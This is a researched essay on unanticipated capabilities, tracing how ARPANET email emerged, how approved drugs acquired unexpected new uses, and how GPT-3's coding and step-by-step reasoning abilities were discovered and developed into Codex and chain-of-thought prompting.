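The laboratories also had trouble sharing programs, which often ran on only one type of machine. Lawrence Roberts, whom Taylor recruited to lead the project, later recalled that everything he had done at his previous laboratory was useless to everyone else because its computer was unique. Over a network, researchers elsewhere could log in to such a computer and run its programs. *The Evolution of ARPANET email* (Hardy, 1996) reports that the plan Roberts wrote for ARPA in June 1968 justified the network on these grounds. *The ARPA Network*, an early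 paper on the project, lists hardware sharing as probably the network's first activity.

Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a Massachusetts firm, built the network, which linked four sites by December 1969. A small computer at each site split outgoing data into packets of 128 bytes, or about 128 characters of text, and sent them over leased telephone lines (Roberts, 1995, *The ARPANET & Computer Networks*).

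Many people at these sites already used mail, but only with others on the same computer. In the 1960s, time-sharing systems began to let many people use one large machine at once from separate terminals. Feinler and Vittal (2022), in *Email Innovation Timeline*, trace the first mail program to MIT in the summer of 1965, when Tom Van Vleck and Noel Morris wrote a MAIL command for a time-sharing system. Messages could be up to 2,592 characters long, and recipients learned of them at their next login. This helped people who worked different hours, but could seem pointless for people in neighbouring offices. One user told Hafner and Lyon that a colleague in the next office constantly sent him mail and was surprised every time the user walked over to reply.

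### How Tomlinson joined two programs

In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, a programmer at BBN, was improving SNDMSG, the mail program for the TENEX operating system. He had earlier written CPYNET, an experimental program for copying files between computers over the ARPANET. Tomlinson (2009) explained in *The First Network Email* that a mailbox was an ordinary file, except that other users could add text to the end but could not read or overwrite what was already there. Delivering a message therefore only meant adding text to a file.

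CPYNET could send and receive files, and Tomlinson made a minor change so that it could also add to an existing file. He then built its code into SNDMSG and used the @ sign to separate a person's name from the name of that person's computer. Late in 1971 he sent test messages between two side-by-side machines connected only through the ARPANET. He forgot the first message, which was probably something like "QWERTYUIOP". Once the program seemed to work, he used it to tell the rest of his group how to send mail over the network.

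This small step was enough because users already had mailboxes, a program for reading them and the habit of sending mail. TENEX ran on most of the network's PDP-10 computers, and by Hardy's count nine of the 24 sites planned for March 1972 had a PDP-10. Tomlinson's program reached TENEX users in the system's next release, early in 1972.

The program also did not need to be sophisticated. Partridge (2008) notes that if the distant computer was down, SNDMSG reported a failure and did not try again. Network mail was very nearly a latent capability of the ARPANET, because Tomlinson changed only the programs on the computers at either end, not the network between them.

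### How mail spread

Stephen Lukasik, who became ARPA's director in 1971, was one of the most enthusiastic early users of electronic mail. He travelled with a 30-pound portable terminal to check his mail over a telephone line, sometimes every hour during a meeting. He pressed his office directors to use mail too, and managers noticed that it was the fastest way to get his approval, according to Hafner and Lyon.

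Reading mail was harder than sending it. The first mail reader printed every message in full, one after another, and had no command for replying. When Lukasik complained that his mail was a mess, Roberts returned the next day with a program, later called RD, that listed the messages and let him file or delete them. Other programmers wrote their own versions, including John Vittal's MSG, which in 1974 offered commands for replying to messages and forwarding them.

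Hardy quotes a 1978 paper in which J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, and Albert Vezza explained the appeal of electronic mail. People could write tersely and make typing mistakes without giving offence, even when writing to someone senior. Unlike a telephone call, mail left a record, needed no small talk and did not require both people to be available at the same time. It was also free to its users, because the government paid for the network, while commercial services such as telex charged for each transmission.

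Several of the builders later described their surprise. Roberts told the interviewer for History of Computer Communications' *Early Surprises* that he had expected mainly computers exchanging programs and data, but found that most people used the network to reach a distant computer from their own terminal. Robert Kahn, who worked on the network at BBN, recalled in the same history that mail probably accounted for more of what people did than anything else. Frank Heart, who led the BBN team, remembered that people had liked mail from the start but that nobody had imagined how much excitement it would cause. He was describing surprise at mail's popularity rather than at the network's ability to carry it.

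### The three-quarters figure

The usual evidence for this popularity is a study that found mail made up three-quarters of ARPANET traffic. Hafner and Lyon date the study to 1973 and report that Lukasik commissioned it. Gizmodo's *In the 1970s, Email Was Special*, which draws on a 2015 interview with Lukasik, attributes the study to the research organisation MITRE and dates the figure to 1974.

Historians have had trouble finding the study said to show that email made up 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973. In the 2004 mailing-list discussion *questions on arpanet*, a researcher asking ARPANET veterans about the study called it "a ghost" because websites cited it without a reference. Partridge (2004) replied that he believed the number but could not recall how anyone had collected it. Another veteran remembered reports from the 1970s and 1980s that remote login was the largest source of traffic.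 The historian Thomas Haigh was still looking for a source in 2020 and suspected that the figure was exaggerated (*Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?*, 2020).

Official statistics do not show how much of the ARPANET's traffic was mail. McKenzie (2012), in *ARPANET traffic statistics*, points to reports covering August 1972 to December 1973, but the researcher who asked in 2004 had already found that they did not count mail separately. According to Roberts, total traffic rose from 100,000 packets a day to 1,000,000 during 1972, the year TENEX sites received Tomlinson's program. The network was also gaining sites quickly, so mail may not have caused most of that growth.

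Mail's share of ARPANET traffic also depends on what one counts. A 640-character message fits into five packets. Typing the same 640 characters to a distant computer that sends each one back for display could generate as many as 1,280 packets. A participant in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 70, Issue 5* recalls that traffic consisted largely of such typing and file transfers, with mail as an addition. Kahn thought that other activities probably transmitted more bits than mail, although people used mail more often.

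These memories are hard to reconcile with Gizmodo's report that mail made up 75% of packets. One possible explanation is that many people read their mail by logging in to a distant computer, and a study could have counted those sessions as mail. But nobody can check this without the study. A researcher writing in 1976, whom Hardy quotes, called mail the "most visible (if not the heaviest)" traffic on the network, which would be an odd description if the researcher knew of a recent measurement that put mail at three-quarters of the traffic.

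Lukasik probably commissioned a study, since he recalled it himself and had a good reason to want one. ARPA's managers and many of its researchers clearly relied on mail by the mid-1970s. The figure comes from memory, the year is uncertain, and the method is unknown.

### What the planners had foreseen

Hardy argues that mail "never factored into early ARPANET plans" and that its creation was "completely unanticipated". Other accounts imply the opposite. Roberts writes in his retrospective that the first published plan, from October 1967, gave five reasons for building the network, the second of which was an electronic mail service. Feinler and Vittal cite this retrospective when describing mail as one rationale for the ARPANET.

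Shoch (2023), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 45, Issue 38*, compared the retrospective with the 1967 paper. The 1967 paper mentions a message service, which could also support teaching and conferences, but adds that this is "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". Roberts included the message service in his later list but left out that remark. Using a network for messages was not new even in 1967, as the paper also notes that earlier attempts at computer networks had usually aimed either to spread work between machines or to handle messages between people.

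In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), Licklider and Taylor described communication as a comparison of the models in people's heads, and believed that computers could help people build and examine such models together. They also predicted that instead of sending letters or telegrams, people would choose whose files to link to their own, and perhaps mark how urgent the matter was. Dave Crocker, who worked on mail from 1972, pointed out in the exchange with Shoch that the article never explicitly describes messages from one person to another, though he thought its vision of people interacting had to lead to them. Licklider and Taylor had foreseen the need for mail, but were vaguer about how the network would provide it.

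In July 1971, months before Tomlinson's test messages, Dick Watson of the Stanford Research Institute in California proposed a "Mail Box Protocol" for the whole ARPANET.

ARPA did not fund the network for mail, but Roberts and others had predicted it. By the definition used here, mail was therefore not an unanticipated capability, and Hardy's claim is too strong. Hardy is right that mail is missing from the 1968 plan and from Licklider's papers of 1960 and 1963, and that ARPA's reports and the journals barely mentioned it until about 1976. Like Edison with music, Roberts listed the use that succeeded but misjudged its importance. *Early Surprises* reports that Roberts had believed mail would be an important use, but this is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1967. He may have changed his mind before mail became popular, or only afterwards.

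Roberts's original priorities were reasonable, because resource sharing also succeeded. In 1973 he surveyed the network's users and estimated that their computing would have cost three times as much without the network. Some projects had no computer of their own and did all their work on distant machines. Hafner and Lyon's statement that very little of the network's capacity ever went to resource sharing therefore looks doubtful, unless they use the term for something narrower than logging in to someone else's computer.

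### The builders as first users

The ARPANET's builders discovered how much mail mattered by using it for their own work. Dan Lynch, another network veteran, said in an interview for *Early Surprises* that the habit began while Tomlinson and Dan Murphy were writing TENEX. They shared one computer, often in 12-hour shifts, and left notes on its disk about what they had done and what now worked. When they connected the system to the ARPANET, they extended the notes to other machines. Tomlinson's own account doesn't mention the shifts, so Lynch may have made the story neater than it was, but both men describe programmers extending a tool they already used.

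Roberts's own change of priorities is better documented. In 1967 he saw little reason for a network of scientific computers to carry messages. A few years later he was writing mail software for his boss and running his office by mail. Lukasik recalled that when he gave Roberts difficult questions, Roberts would send them to experts, who passed them to their graduate students, and Roberts usually had several answers within a day. The 1967 plan was based on scientists' computing needs, and Roberts learned how useful mail was to managers by running a project spread across the country.

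Because the users were programmers, they could also fix whatever annoyed them. Roberts, for example, wrote RD overnight. Edison's company had depended on exhibitors and distant saloon owners to learn what the public would pay for.

Builders who make tools for themselves can easily mistake their own tastes for everyone's. The first people to use network mail were comfortable at a keyboard, had access to expensive computers and did not pay for the messages they sent, so their enthusiasm in 1973 was weak evidence of what an ordinary office would want. Somewhat better evidence came in April 1977, when the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer (1977) reported that managers and operations staff, as well as engineers and researchers, were using ARPANET mail many times a day.

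## New uses of approved drugs

People remember the phonograph, the Audion and network mail partly because they turned out to have unexpected uses. Hardly anyone writes the history of a device that did only what its makers intended. Collecting more famous cases cannot show how common unexpected uses are, because such uses are often what made the cases famous. Measuring that requires a full sample of inventions, picked without regard to how they turned out, and a record of what each was originally for.

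Prescription drugs supply both. An American company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it for at least one stated use, and the agency's records include ordinary drugs as well as famous ones. About 21% of American prescriptions are "off-label", meaning they are for purposes the FDA has not approved, according to an estimate that Andriani and colleagues cite.

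### A count of 83 drugs

Andriani and colleagues studied the 83 drugs with new active molecules in their sample of FDA approvals from 1998 to 2000. Using DrugDex, a commercial database that covers both approved and off-label uses, they compared each drug's uses when it entered the market with those it had acquired by 2013. They excluded later uses rated ineffective in DrugDex. The drugs entered the market with a total of 151 uses and acquired 430 more, about five new uses per drug.

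Many of those 430 uses were modest extensions, so Andriani and colleagues next picked out the exaptations, meaning uses for which nobody had designed the drug. They used a standard classification that sorts diseases into 17 general classes and then into sub-classes, and provisionally counted a later use as an exaptation if it fell in a different class or sub-class from the original. Tolcapone, for example, entered the market as a treatment for Parkinson's disease, which is in the nervous system class, and doctors later used it for depression, which is in the mental disorders class. When a use matched several diseases, the researchers counted the disease closest to the original one in the classification, which made an exaptation harder to claim.

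This procedure flagged 224 uses, some of them wrongly. A drug that relieves cancer pain, for instance, can be classed as a tumour treatment. Two coders therefore read about how each drug acts in the body and judged every later use individually, doing more research whenever they disagreed. They accepted 162 of the 224 and added 20 that the classification had placed close to the original use. That makes 182, although the main results give 179. Either figure is 42% of the later uses. The 26 uses published before the drug reached the market did not count.

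The average of 2.2 exaptations per drug is misleading, because 46 of the 83 drugs never acquired a use that the coders considered new in function, while one acquired 45. That drug was apparently thalidomide, which Andriani and colleagues call the most extreme case in their data. Without it, the average falls to about 1.6 and the share of later uses that were exaptations falls to about 35%, assuming that all of thalidomide's later uses were exaptations.

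Andriani and colleagues also graded how much each later use changed medicine, and called a use radical if it offered a new or greatly improved treatment for a disease that previously had poor treatments or none. Only about 20 of the later uses (4.6%) were radical. About 95% of these were exaptations. About 85% were in a different general class of disease from the original use, compared with about 40% of the uses that were not radical.

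This suggests that the most valuable unexpected uses are for diseases far from a drug's original target, but the numbers are small, and thalidomide alone accounts for seven of the 20 or so radical uses. The link may also result partly from the definitions. Companies have already been working on diseases close to the original target, so those diseases are more likely to have decent treatments, which leaves less room for a radical improvement.

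### Sildenafil and thalidomide

Sildenafil, sold as Viagra, is probably the best-known example of a drug with an unexpected effect. *Capturing the Unexpected Benefits of Medical Research* (Pritchard, 2001) includes an account by Gill Samuels of Pfizer, which developed the drug. In 1985 Pfizer began looking for a drug that would lower blood pressure, partly by relaxing blood vessels. A chemical messenger called cyclic GMP helps the muscle in vessel walls relax, and Pfizer's chemists made a compound that blocks an enzyme that breaks it down. The company then decided to test the compound against angina, chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart.

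Sildenafil did little for angina. But in a ten-day study, some healthy volunteers reported erections, along with headaches, indigestion and muscle pain, according to *Established and emerging therapeutic uses of PDE type 5 inhibitors*. This happened only at high doses and towards the end of the study, when they were taking the drug three times a day.

Research elsewhere made this side effect look worth pursuing. According to *Future perspectives for PDE5 inhibitors*, three groups identified nitric oxide as the molecule involved in erections between 1991 and 1992. Nitric oxide works through cyclic GMP, the messenger that sildenafil preserves. Pfizer turned to erectile dysfunction in 1992 and began a pilot study late in 1993. Researchers had no agreed way to measure success outside a clinic, so Pfizer had to develop its own questionnaire. It went on to test the drug in studies of 4,000 to 5,000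 people.

Someone who knew both the compound and the new research might have predicted the result, but Samuels recalls that very few people thought a pill could help. Pfizer learned of the effect from its volunteers, so the capability was unanticipated.

*A Systematic Review of Sildenafil Mortality Through the Years* reports that the FDA approved sildenafil for erectile dysfunction on 27 March 1998. The drug therefore falls within the period that Andriani and colleagues studied, but their method cannot count the unexpected discovery of this use because it came before approval. Sildenafil is also approved for pulmonary hypertension, or high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. This condition is classified far from erectile dysfunction, but it is close to what Pfizer wanted to treat in 1985.

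Andriani and colleagues recount that thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and was withdrawn in 1962 because it caused severe malformations in unborn children. In 1964 a doctor named Sheskin gave it to a patient with a very painful complication of leprosy, hoping only to sedate the patient, but the complication cleared up. Researchers later found that thalidomide also worked against graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's body, and against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers have traced these later uses to at least seven molecular pathways, none of which anyone had expected.

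Andriani and colleagues counted uses from the date of the foreign approval for the 18 drugs in their sample that another country had approved before the FDA did. Thalidomide's uses therefore accumulated over 57 years, compared with 15 for a drug first sold in 1998. The longer period probably explains some of thalidomide's lead, but hardly all of it.

### Whether the first approved use shows what a company expected

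A company's first application to a regulator is partly a business decision, so it may not include every use the company expected. Gupta and Kao (2024) give the example of Remicade, an antibody drug from Janssen. In 1998 Janssen sought the drug's first American approval for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, even though an early study in rheumatoid arthritis had already succeeded. Crohn's offered a potentially quicker route to approval. Arthritis was therefore not a surprise use, even though it was missing from the first label.

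Searching for earlier papers catches this mistake only if somebody published the result. Andriani and colleagues report that their patent search made little difference to the count. They cite research on the drugs approved in 1998 that found that users, mainly doctors, discovered most of the later uses. This makes it less likely that the companies already knew about these uses, although a doctor can independently discover a use that a company has tested and put aside.

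It is also hard to say when a function is new. Companies first tested alpha-blockers as treatments for high blood pressure. These drugs block certain receptors in the arteries. The urinary tract has the same receptors, so alpha-blockers also relieve the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. Annetine Gelijns and Alan Moskowitz of Columbia University write in Pritchard that this took another 20 years to establish. One could call it a new function or the old function in a different organ. *Functional diversification and exaptation* (Andriani and Cattani, 2022) discusses how such mechanisms help generate new uses.

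The 42% is therefore the share of recorded later uses that informed readers considered different in kind. The share that surprised the companies could be lower, because companies don't disclose everything they know.

### Best-selling drugs

In a 1998 article, Gelijns and co-authors found that secondary uses of the 20 best-selling drugs in the United States in 1993 brought in 40% of those drugs' revenue by 1995. But best-sellers are another sample selected for success, since having many uses can help a drug become a best-seller.

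In a British check reported in Pritchard, researchers sent questionnaires to the makers of 50 leading products and received answers about 40. Later or unlicensed uses made up 25% of the value of prescriptions whose purpose the researchers could identify. They found no later use for 19 of the 40 products, while later uses exceeded 70% for three. For the eight drugs that were also in the American study, the British figure was 56%, so the choice of drugs seems to explain much of the difference between the two studies. The pattern among top sellers has continued. Evaluate's *Blockbusters By Indication* reports that, of the 20 drugs with the highest peak sales potential, only Trikafta, for cystic fibrosis, has a single approved use.

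Some secondary uses are expected. The best-sellers of 1993 included ACE inhibitors, which companies first sold for high blood pressure and later for heart failure. The cardiologist Philip Poole-Wilson explains in the same volume that doctors in the 1970s thought a drug for heart failure should widen the blood vessels. ACE inhibitors did this, so they were an obvious choice to try.

Beta-blockers are a better example of an unexpected benefit. Doctors used them for angina and high blood pressure but thought they would harm a failing heart, which seemed to need the stimulation these drugs block. Swedish researchers reported a benefit in 1975, but their study had no control group, and British doctors were sceptical. In a 1980s trial, researchers gave patients with severe heart failure full doses of one beta-blocker from the start and found that it increased deaths.

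Larger trials later reversed this view. In one, 145 of the 1,990 patients on a beta-blocker died over an average of a year, compared with 217 of the 2,001 on a placebo. Poole-Wilson attributes the change to a better understanding of the physiology and, above all, to doctors learning to adjust the treatment to each patient. A trial with the wrong dosing can therefore make a useful capability look dangerous.

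### What happens when generics arrive

Searching for new uses costs money, and a company can lose its reason to pay for the search while the drug is still on sale. In *Missing Markets for Innovation*, Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025) studied 990 drugs that the FDA first approved between 1985 and 2014. They estimated when each company could expect to lose its exclusive right to sell the drug, using the date when the FDA approved the first generic (a copy made by another firm) or when the last patent or other legal protection expired, whichever came first. The average drug had about 13 years of exclusivity.

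The FDA approved 511 new uses for these drugs, but only 23 of those approvals came after exclusivity ended. About 7% of the drugs gained a new use in the tenth year before exclusivity ended, and that yearly rate then fell steadily to almost zero.

The FDA approved the diabetes drug metformin in 1995, and generics arrived in 2002. Around that time, cancer doctors began to find tentative evidence that it might prevent or treat tumours, but no company would pay for a clinical trial. A company could probably have patented the new use. But once a trial had shown that metformin worked, doctors could have prescribed the cheap generic, and the company would have had to sue patients or their doctors to enforce the patent. Budish and colleagues cite a 2023 review that still called for well-designed trials.

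Approvals might also fall because researchers run out of promising ideas as a drug ages, or because companies rush to develop all the worthwhile uses before the deadline. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations in several ways.

Budish and colleagues first compared drugs with longer and shorter periods of exclusivity. Companies usually patent a molecule long before it reaches the market, so slow trials or a late start use up some of the patent's life. These delays vary for reasons that they consider unrelated to how many diseases the drug could treat. Each extra year of exclusivity was associated with about 0.02 more approved uses per drug, compared with an average of 0.52. An extra year should make no difference if companies were just running out of ideas. The result was similar when they considered only the earliest patent to expire, which makes it less likely that the result reflects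 extra patents obtained to protect the most promising drugs.

The same study also found that when exclusivity ended and generics arrived, approvals of pills combining the same molecule with another drug more than doubled that year and stayed high. Each combination counts as a new drug with its own legal protection. Companies were therefore still interested in the molecules, but not in work that a generic maker could benefit from for free. Publicly funded papers on the average drug continued at about ten a year, while papers without public funding declined.

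The evidence that incentives matter is good, but it does not show that many uses remain undiscovered. Combining two known drugs may not require discovering a new use for either. The comparison of exclusivity periods is more relevant, but drugs with quick trials may also be easier to test against other diseases. They would then have both longer exclusivity and more approved uses, even if the longer exclusivity did not cause the additional uses.

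Budish and colleagues estimate that American drug development has missed between 200 and 800 new uses. They multiply 0.02 uses a year by 5 or 20 extra years of exclusivity to get 0.1 or 0.4 uses per drug, then multiply by the roughly 2,000 comparable drugs approved since 1962. The range doesn't include the statistical margin of error in the 0.02, which would widen it to roughly 80 to 1,300.

They put the cost to society at $2.5 trillion to $10 trillion. The estimate assumes that each missing use would be worth half a billion dollars a year and would never become obsolete. Some patients may also already get part of the benefit through off-label prescriptions. The total is therefore much less certain than the finding that approvals nearly stop.

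### Who has a reason to look

Andriani and colleagues found 5.2 later uses per drug, ten times the 0.52 that Budish and colleagues found. The samples overlap only in part, but the main reason for the difference is probably that DrugDex includes uses that doctors have tried and written up, while an FDA approval requires a company to pay for trials. Budish and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a new use to market costs about $300 million.

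The approved uses also tend to be closer to the original use, with only 26% in a different broad area of disease. Eli Lilly's Gemzar, for example, gained approval for pancreatic cancer in 1996, then for lung, breast and ovarian cancer over the next ten years. Its earlier history was less predictable, since Lilly had begun developing it as an antiviral before finding that it killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

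The number of known uses therefore depends on both what the molecule can do and who has a reason to look. A company with years of exclusivity left has a reason to run trials, and a doctor whose patient hasn't been helped by standard treatments has a reason to experiment, but neither necessarily has a reason to tell everyone else. Von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong point out in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* that doctors use their discoveries to help their own patients but often gain little from spreading them.

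Off-label use is also a poor substitute for testing. Budish and colleagues cite a study of 169 common drugs that found high rates of off-label prescribing without good scientific support. They also cite evidence that a drug's market grows significantly when a regulator approves a new use, but not when researchers only report one from a trial. A useful discovery can therefore go largely unused for years, while doctors keep prescribing other drugs for conditions those drugs do not help.

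Some companies have searched more systematically. While developing the arthritis drug Celebrex, Monsanto's researchers looked through population studies of similar drugs for other effects, according to Gelijns and Moskowitz in Pritchard. This led them to familial polyposis, an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel. The method works best when people have already been taking similar drugs for years.

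For other drugs, the clues have to come from patients. Minoxidil, a treatment for high blood pressure, caused unwanted hair growth and then became a treatment for baldness. Doctors noticed by chance that the antidepressant bupropion reduced the desire to smoke, and it gained approval for that use in 1997. Most databases of patients' experiences concentrate on side effects, so they can reveal new uses like minoxidil's but may miss ones like bupropion's. Gelijns and Moskowitz proposed registries in which doctors would also report unexpected benefits.

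## GPT-3: writing code and reasoning step by step

GPT-3 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI built to find out whether a bigger model could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. It could, as OpenAI had hoped. OpenAI also found that GPT-3 could write short computer programs, and went on to build Codex, a specialised programming model, as a result. Early users found that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when it wrote out the steps, which led developers to train later models to work step by step.

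### What OpenAI set out to test

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task, which took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. People need far fewer. For example, someone who reads two descriptions of people acting bravely can write a third. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted a model that could likewise do a task given only a few examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* calls this ability in-context learning.

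OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, could barely do this. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic, described the model's attempts at translation in an interview published as *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023). After five examples of English sentences with French translations, GPT-2 would translate a sixth sentence, but so badly that looking up each word in a dictionary might have worked better. People disagreed about whether this was the start of something important or just a bot that was bad at French.

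Brown and colleagues had reasons to think that in-context learning might improve with model size. In about two years, language models had grown from 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that include the weights) to 17 billion. Each increase had brought improvements, and the models' average prediction error had fallen along a smooth curve. To test whether in-context learning would improve too, they trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 was the largest, ten times the size of any earlier model of its type.

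The results supported the hypothesis. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score beat those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. The benefit of examples often grew with the size of the model. OpenAI had therefore both aimed for in-context learning and predicted it. Others could have predicted it too, because GPT-2 could already produce some French, though badly.

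### Python, JavaScript and a user's tweet

Programming was not among the groups of tasks in the GPT-3 paper. Accounts of how OpenAI learned that GPT-3 could write code usually cite a remark Amodei made at a conference in February 2023. The remark appears in The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, which is probably a reprint of *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, a Washington Post story by De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku (2023).

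According to the report, Amodei said that OpenAI had found unanticipated capabilities while training GPT-3, such as speaking Italian and writing code in Python. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei added that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of what a model can do. The list of skills is the reporters' paraphrase, and the report does not identify the user or the tweet.

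Amodei said more about Python in the interview that September. The conventional wisdom had been that language models could not reason at all. GPT-3's programs were very simple, and it could have memorised much of what it wrote. But it could also handle new situations and write code that Amodei thought did not exist on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. OpenAI had made no special effort to teach GPT-3 Python. It had collected text from the web, perhaps 0.1% to 1% of which was Python.

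These are memories from about three years later, but earlier evidence supports them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's early investigation of GPT-3 found it could write simple Python programs from short descriptions, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. The paper also reports that OpenAI collected code in May 2020, the same month as the GPT-3 paper, to train a specialised model. OpenAI had therefore probably noticed that GPT-3 could write Python before outside users had much chance to point it out.

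OpenAI did not aim for GPT-3 to program, and Amodei's surprise suggests that its builders did not predict that it would. It is less certain whether anyone else did. Researchers had wanted computers to write programs since at least the 1960s, and some were already training language models on code in 2020 and would have expected those models to produce it. The surprise was how little code GPT-3 needed among its other training text. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* later called the skill "not too surprising" because the internet has so much code to imitate, but that was easier to see once models could do it.

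The JavaScript websites should have been less surprising, because a team that had seen GPT-3 write Python had good reason to suspect that it could use other popular languages. The user contributed by trying one and telling people about it.

### From GPT-3 to Codex

Amodei reasoned that if GPT-3 could learn some Python from so little data, a model trained on much more code would do far better. OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes, and used them to train models with up to 12 billion parameters, which it called Codex.

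Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 164 programming problems, which they wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem describes a small piece of a program, such as a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and the model has to write the code. They ran the code on an average of about eight tests per problem, a fairer check than comparing it with a single reference answer, since very different programs can do the same job.

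| Model | Parameters | Problems solved with one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT model without extra training on code | 12 billion | 0% |
| GPT-J, another group's model, trained partly on code | 6 billion | 11.4% |
| Small Codex | 300 million | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% |
| Codex with further training on correct, self-contained functions | 12 billion | 37.7% |

With 100 attempts at each problem, the main Codex model solved 70.2% of them at least once.

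Chen and colleagues' summary gives GPT-3's score as zero, but the model in their chart has 12 billion parameters, not the full GPT-3's 175 billion. The full model may have solved a few of the problems. The zero is still a reason to be cautious about benchmarks, because OpenAI had started the project after seeing a GPT model write working Python. A pass-or-fail test can miss a skill that is real but weak.

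Codex's much greater skill came from its training on code, not from GPT-3. Starting from a GPT model made training faster, but Chen and colleagues were surprised that the final results were no better than when they trained on the code from scratch. They suggested that the head start made no difference because they had so much code. GPT-3's simple programs were therefore useful mainly as a clue about what to build next, much as Harold Arnold saw from a faulty Audion what a tube with a better vacuum could do.

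A version of Codex went into GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. Some GPT-3 users had expected something similar. A programmer commenting on *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, called an existing tool, TabNine, barely useful but could imagine its successors radically changing programming. TabNine's largest free model later solved 2.6% of Chen and colleagues' problems.

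### One problem with and without steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) use an arithmetic problem in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* to show what written steps can do. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. Their ordinary prompt begins with another problem, about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and gives only its answer, 11. The prompt then asks how many apples the cafeteria has, and the model answers 27 instead of 9.

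In the second version, the tennis example includes the working. Two cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The apple question is the same, but now the model writes out its own working. It calculates 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

The steps help because the model does a limited amount of calculation before each token. To answer immediately, it has to do both the subtraction and the addition at once. If it writes down the 3 first, that number becomes part of the text from which it predicts what comes next, and only the addition is left. *Inner Monologue*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, compares this to working memory. It also speculates that models did not write out steps without being asked because people rarely show their working in the ordinary text that models learn to imitate.

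Each step still has to be right. In the essay's example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a five-step problem about 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 95% of the time. Splitting a problem into easier steps can therefore help a great deal, but a small model may make too many mistakes on each step to benefit.

### The experiments of 2022

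Wei and colleagues, who worked at Google, called their method chain-of-thought prompting. They wrote eight solved examples that showed the working, and used the same eight for most of their arithmetic tests. They tested the method on several families of models, including versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had up to 540 billion parameters. The method raised the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to a table in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022). The previous best was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 paired with a second program that checked its answers.

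Wei and colleagues found that the method helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Performance on problems that needed only one step also improved little, if at all.

Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for the gains. The improvement might have come from the extra computation a model does when it writes more tokens, so they had it write a row of dots, the same length as the equation it needed, before answering. This made almost no difference. The worked examples might also have reminded the model of useful facts, but the gains disappeared when the examples gave the same working after the answer. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much with GSM8K. These tests are good evidence that the model was using what it had written to reach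 its answer.

Kojima and colleagues then found that the model did not need examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question and let the model write its working. They then gave that working back to the model in a second prompt and asked for the final answer. Most of their tests used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Its scores on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems, were as follows.

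| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Eight solved examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The model had the same weights in all four rows, so the gains came from the prompt alone. The same sentence raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. It did not improve scores on common-sense questions.

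Some of the low starting scores are misleading, however. One test asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had either flipped it or left it alone. Without written steps, the model scored 12.8% with one wording of the request for an answer and 53.8%, about what guessing would achieve, with another. With steps, it scored around 90% with either wording. On MultiArith, changing the wording raised the score without steps only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so the large improvement from writing out steps is much more convincing there.

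### The users who noticed first

Kojima and colleagues' main model had received extra training since 2020, so their results do not prove that the original GPT-3 had the same ability. The original model's first users provide better evidence. *Inner Monologue* dates the discovery to July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper and about 18 months before Wei and colleagues published their paper.

Some of those users were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. They found that the model failed at most simple multiplication but could often succeed if a character in the story worked through the problem step by step. The game's makers had intended it for fantasy role-playing, but *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains that players could steer it onto any topic, which in practice gave them access to GPT-3's full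 range of abilities. The game let people experiment with the model even if they had no other way to use it.

This still took skill and patience. The LessWrong post describes how its author got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by dividing the work between two copies of the model. One copy picked out the first number, and the other kept a running total. The author almost gave up several times before finding prompts that worked. A reader who pasted a similar question into AI Dungeon got back little more than the name of a function that would supposedly do the job. Someone who tried the model for five minutes could easily have concluded that it couldn't add up a list.

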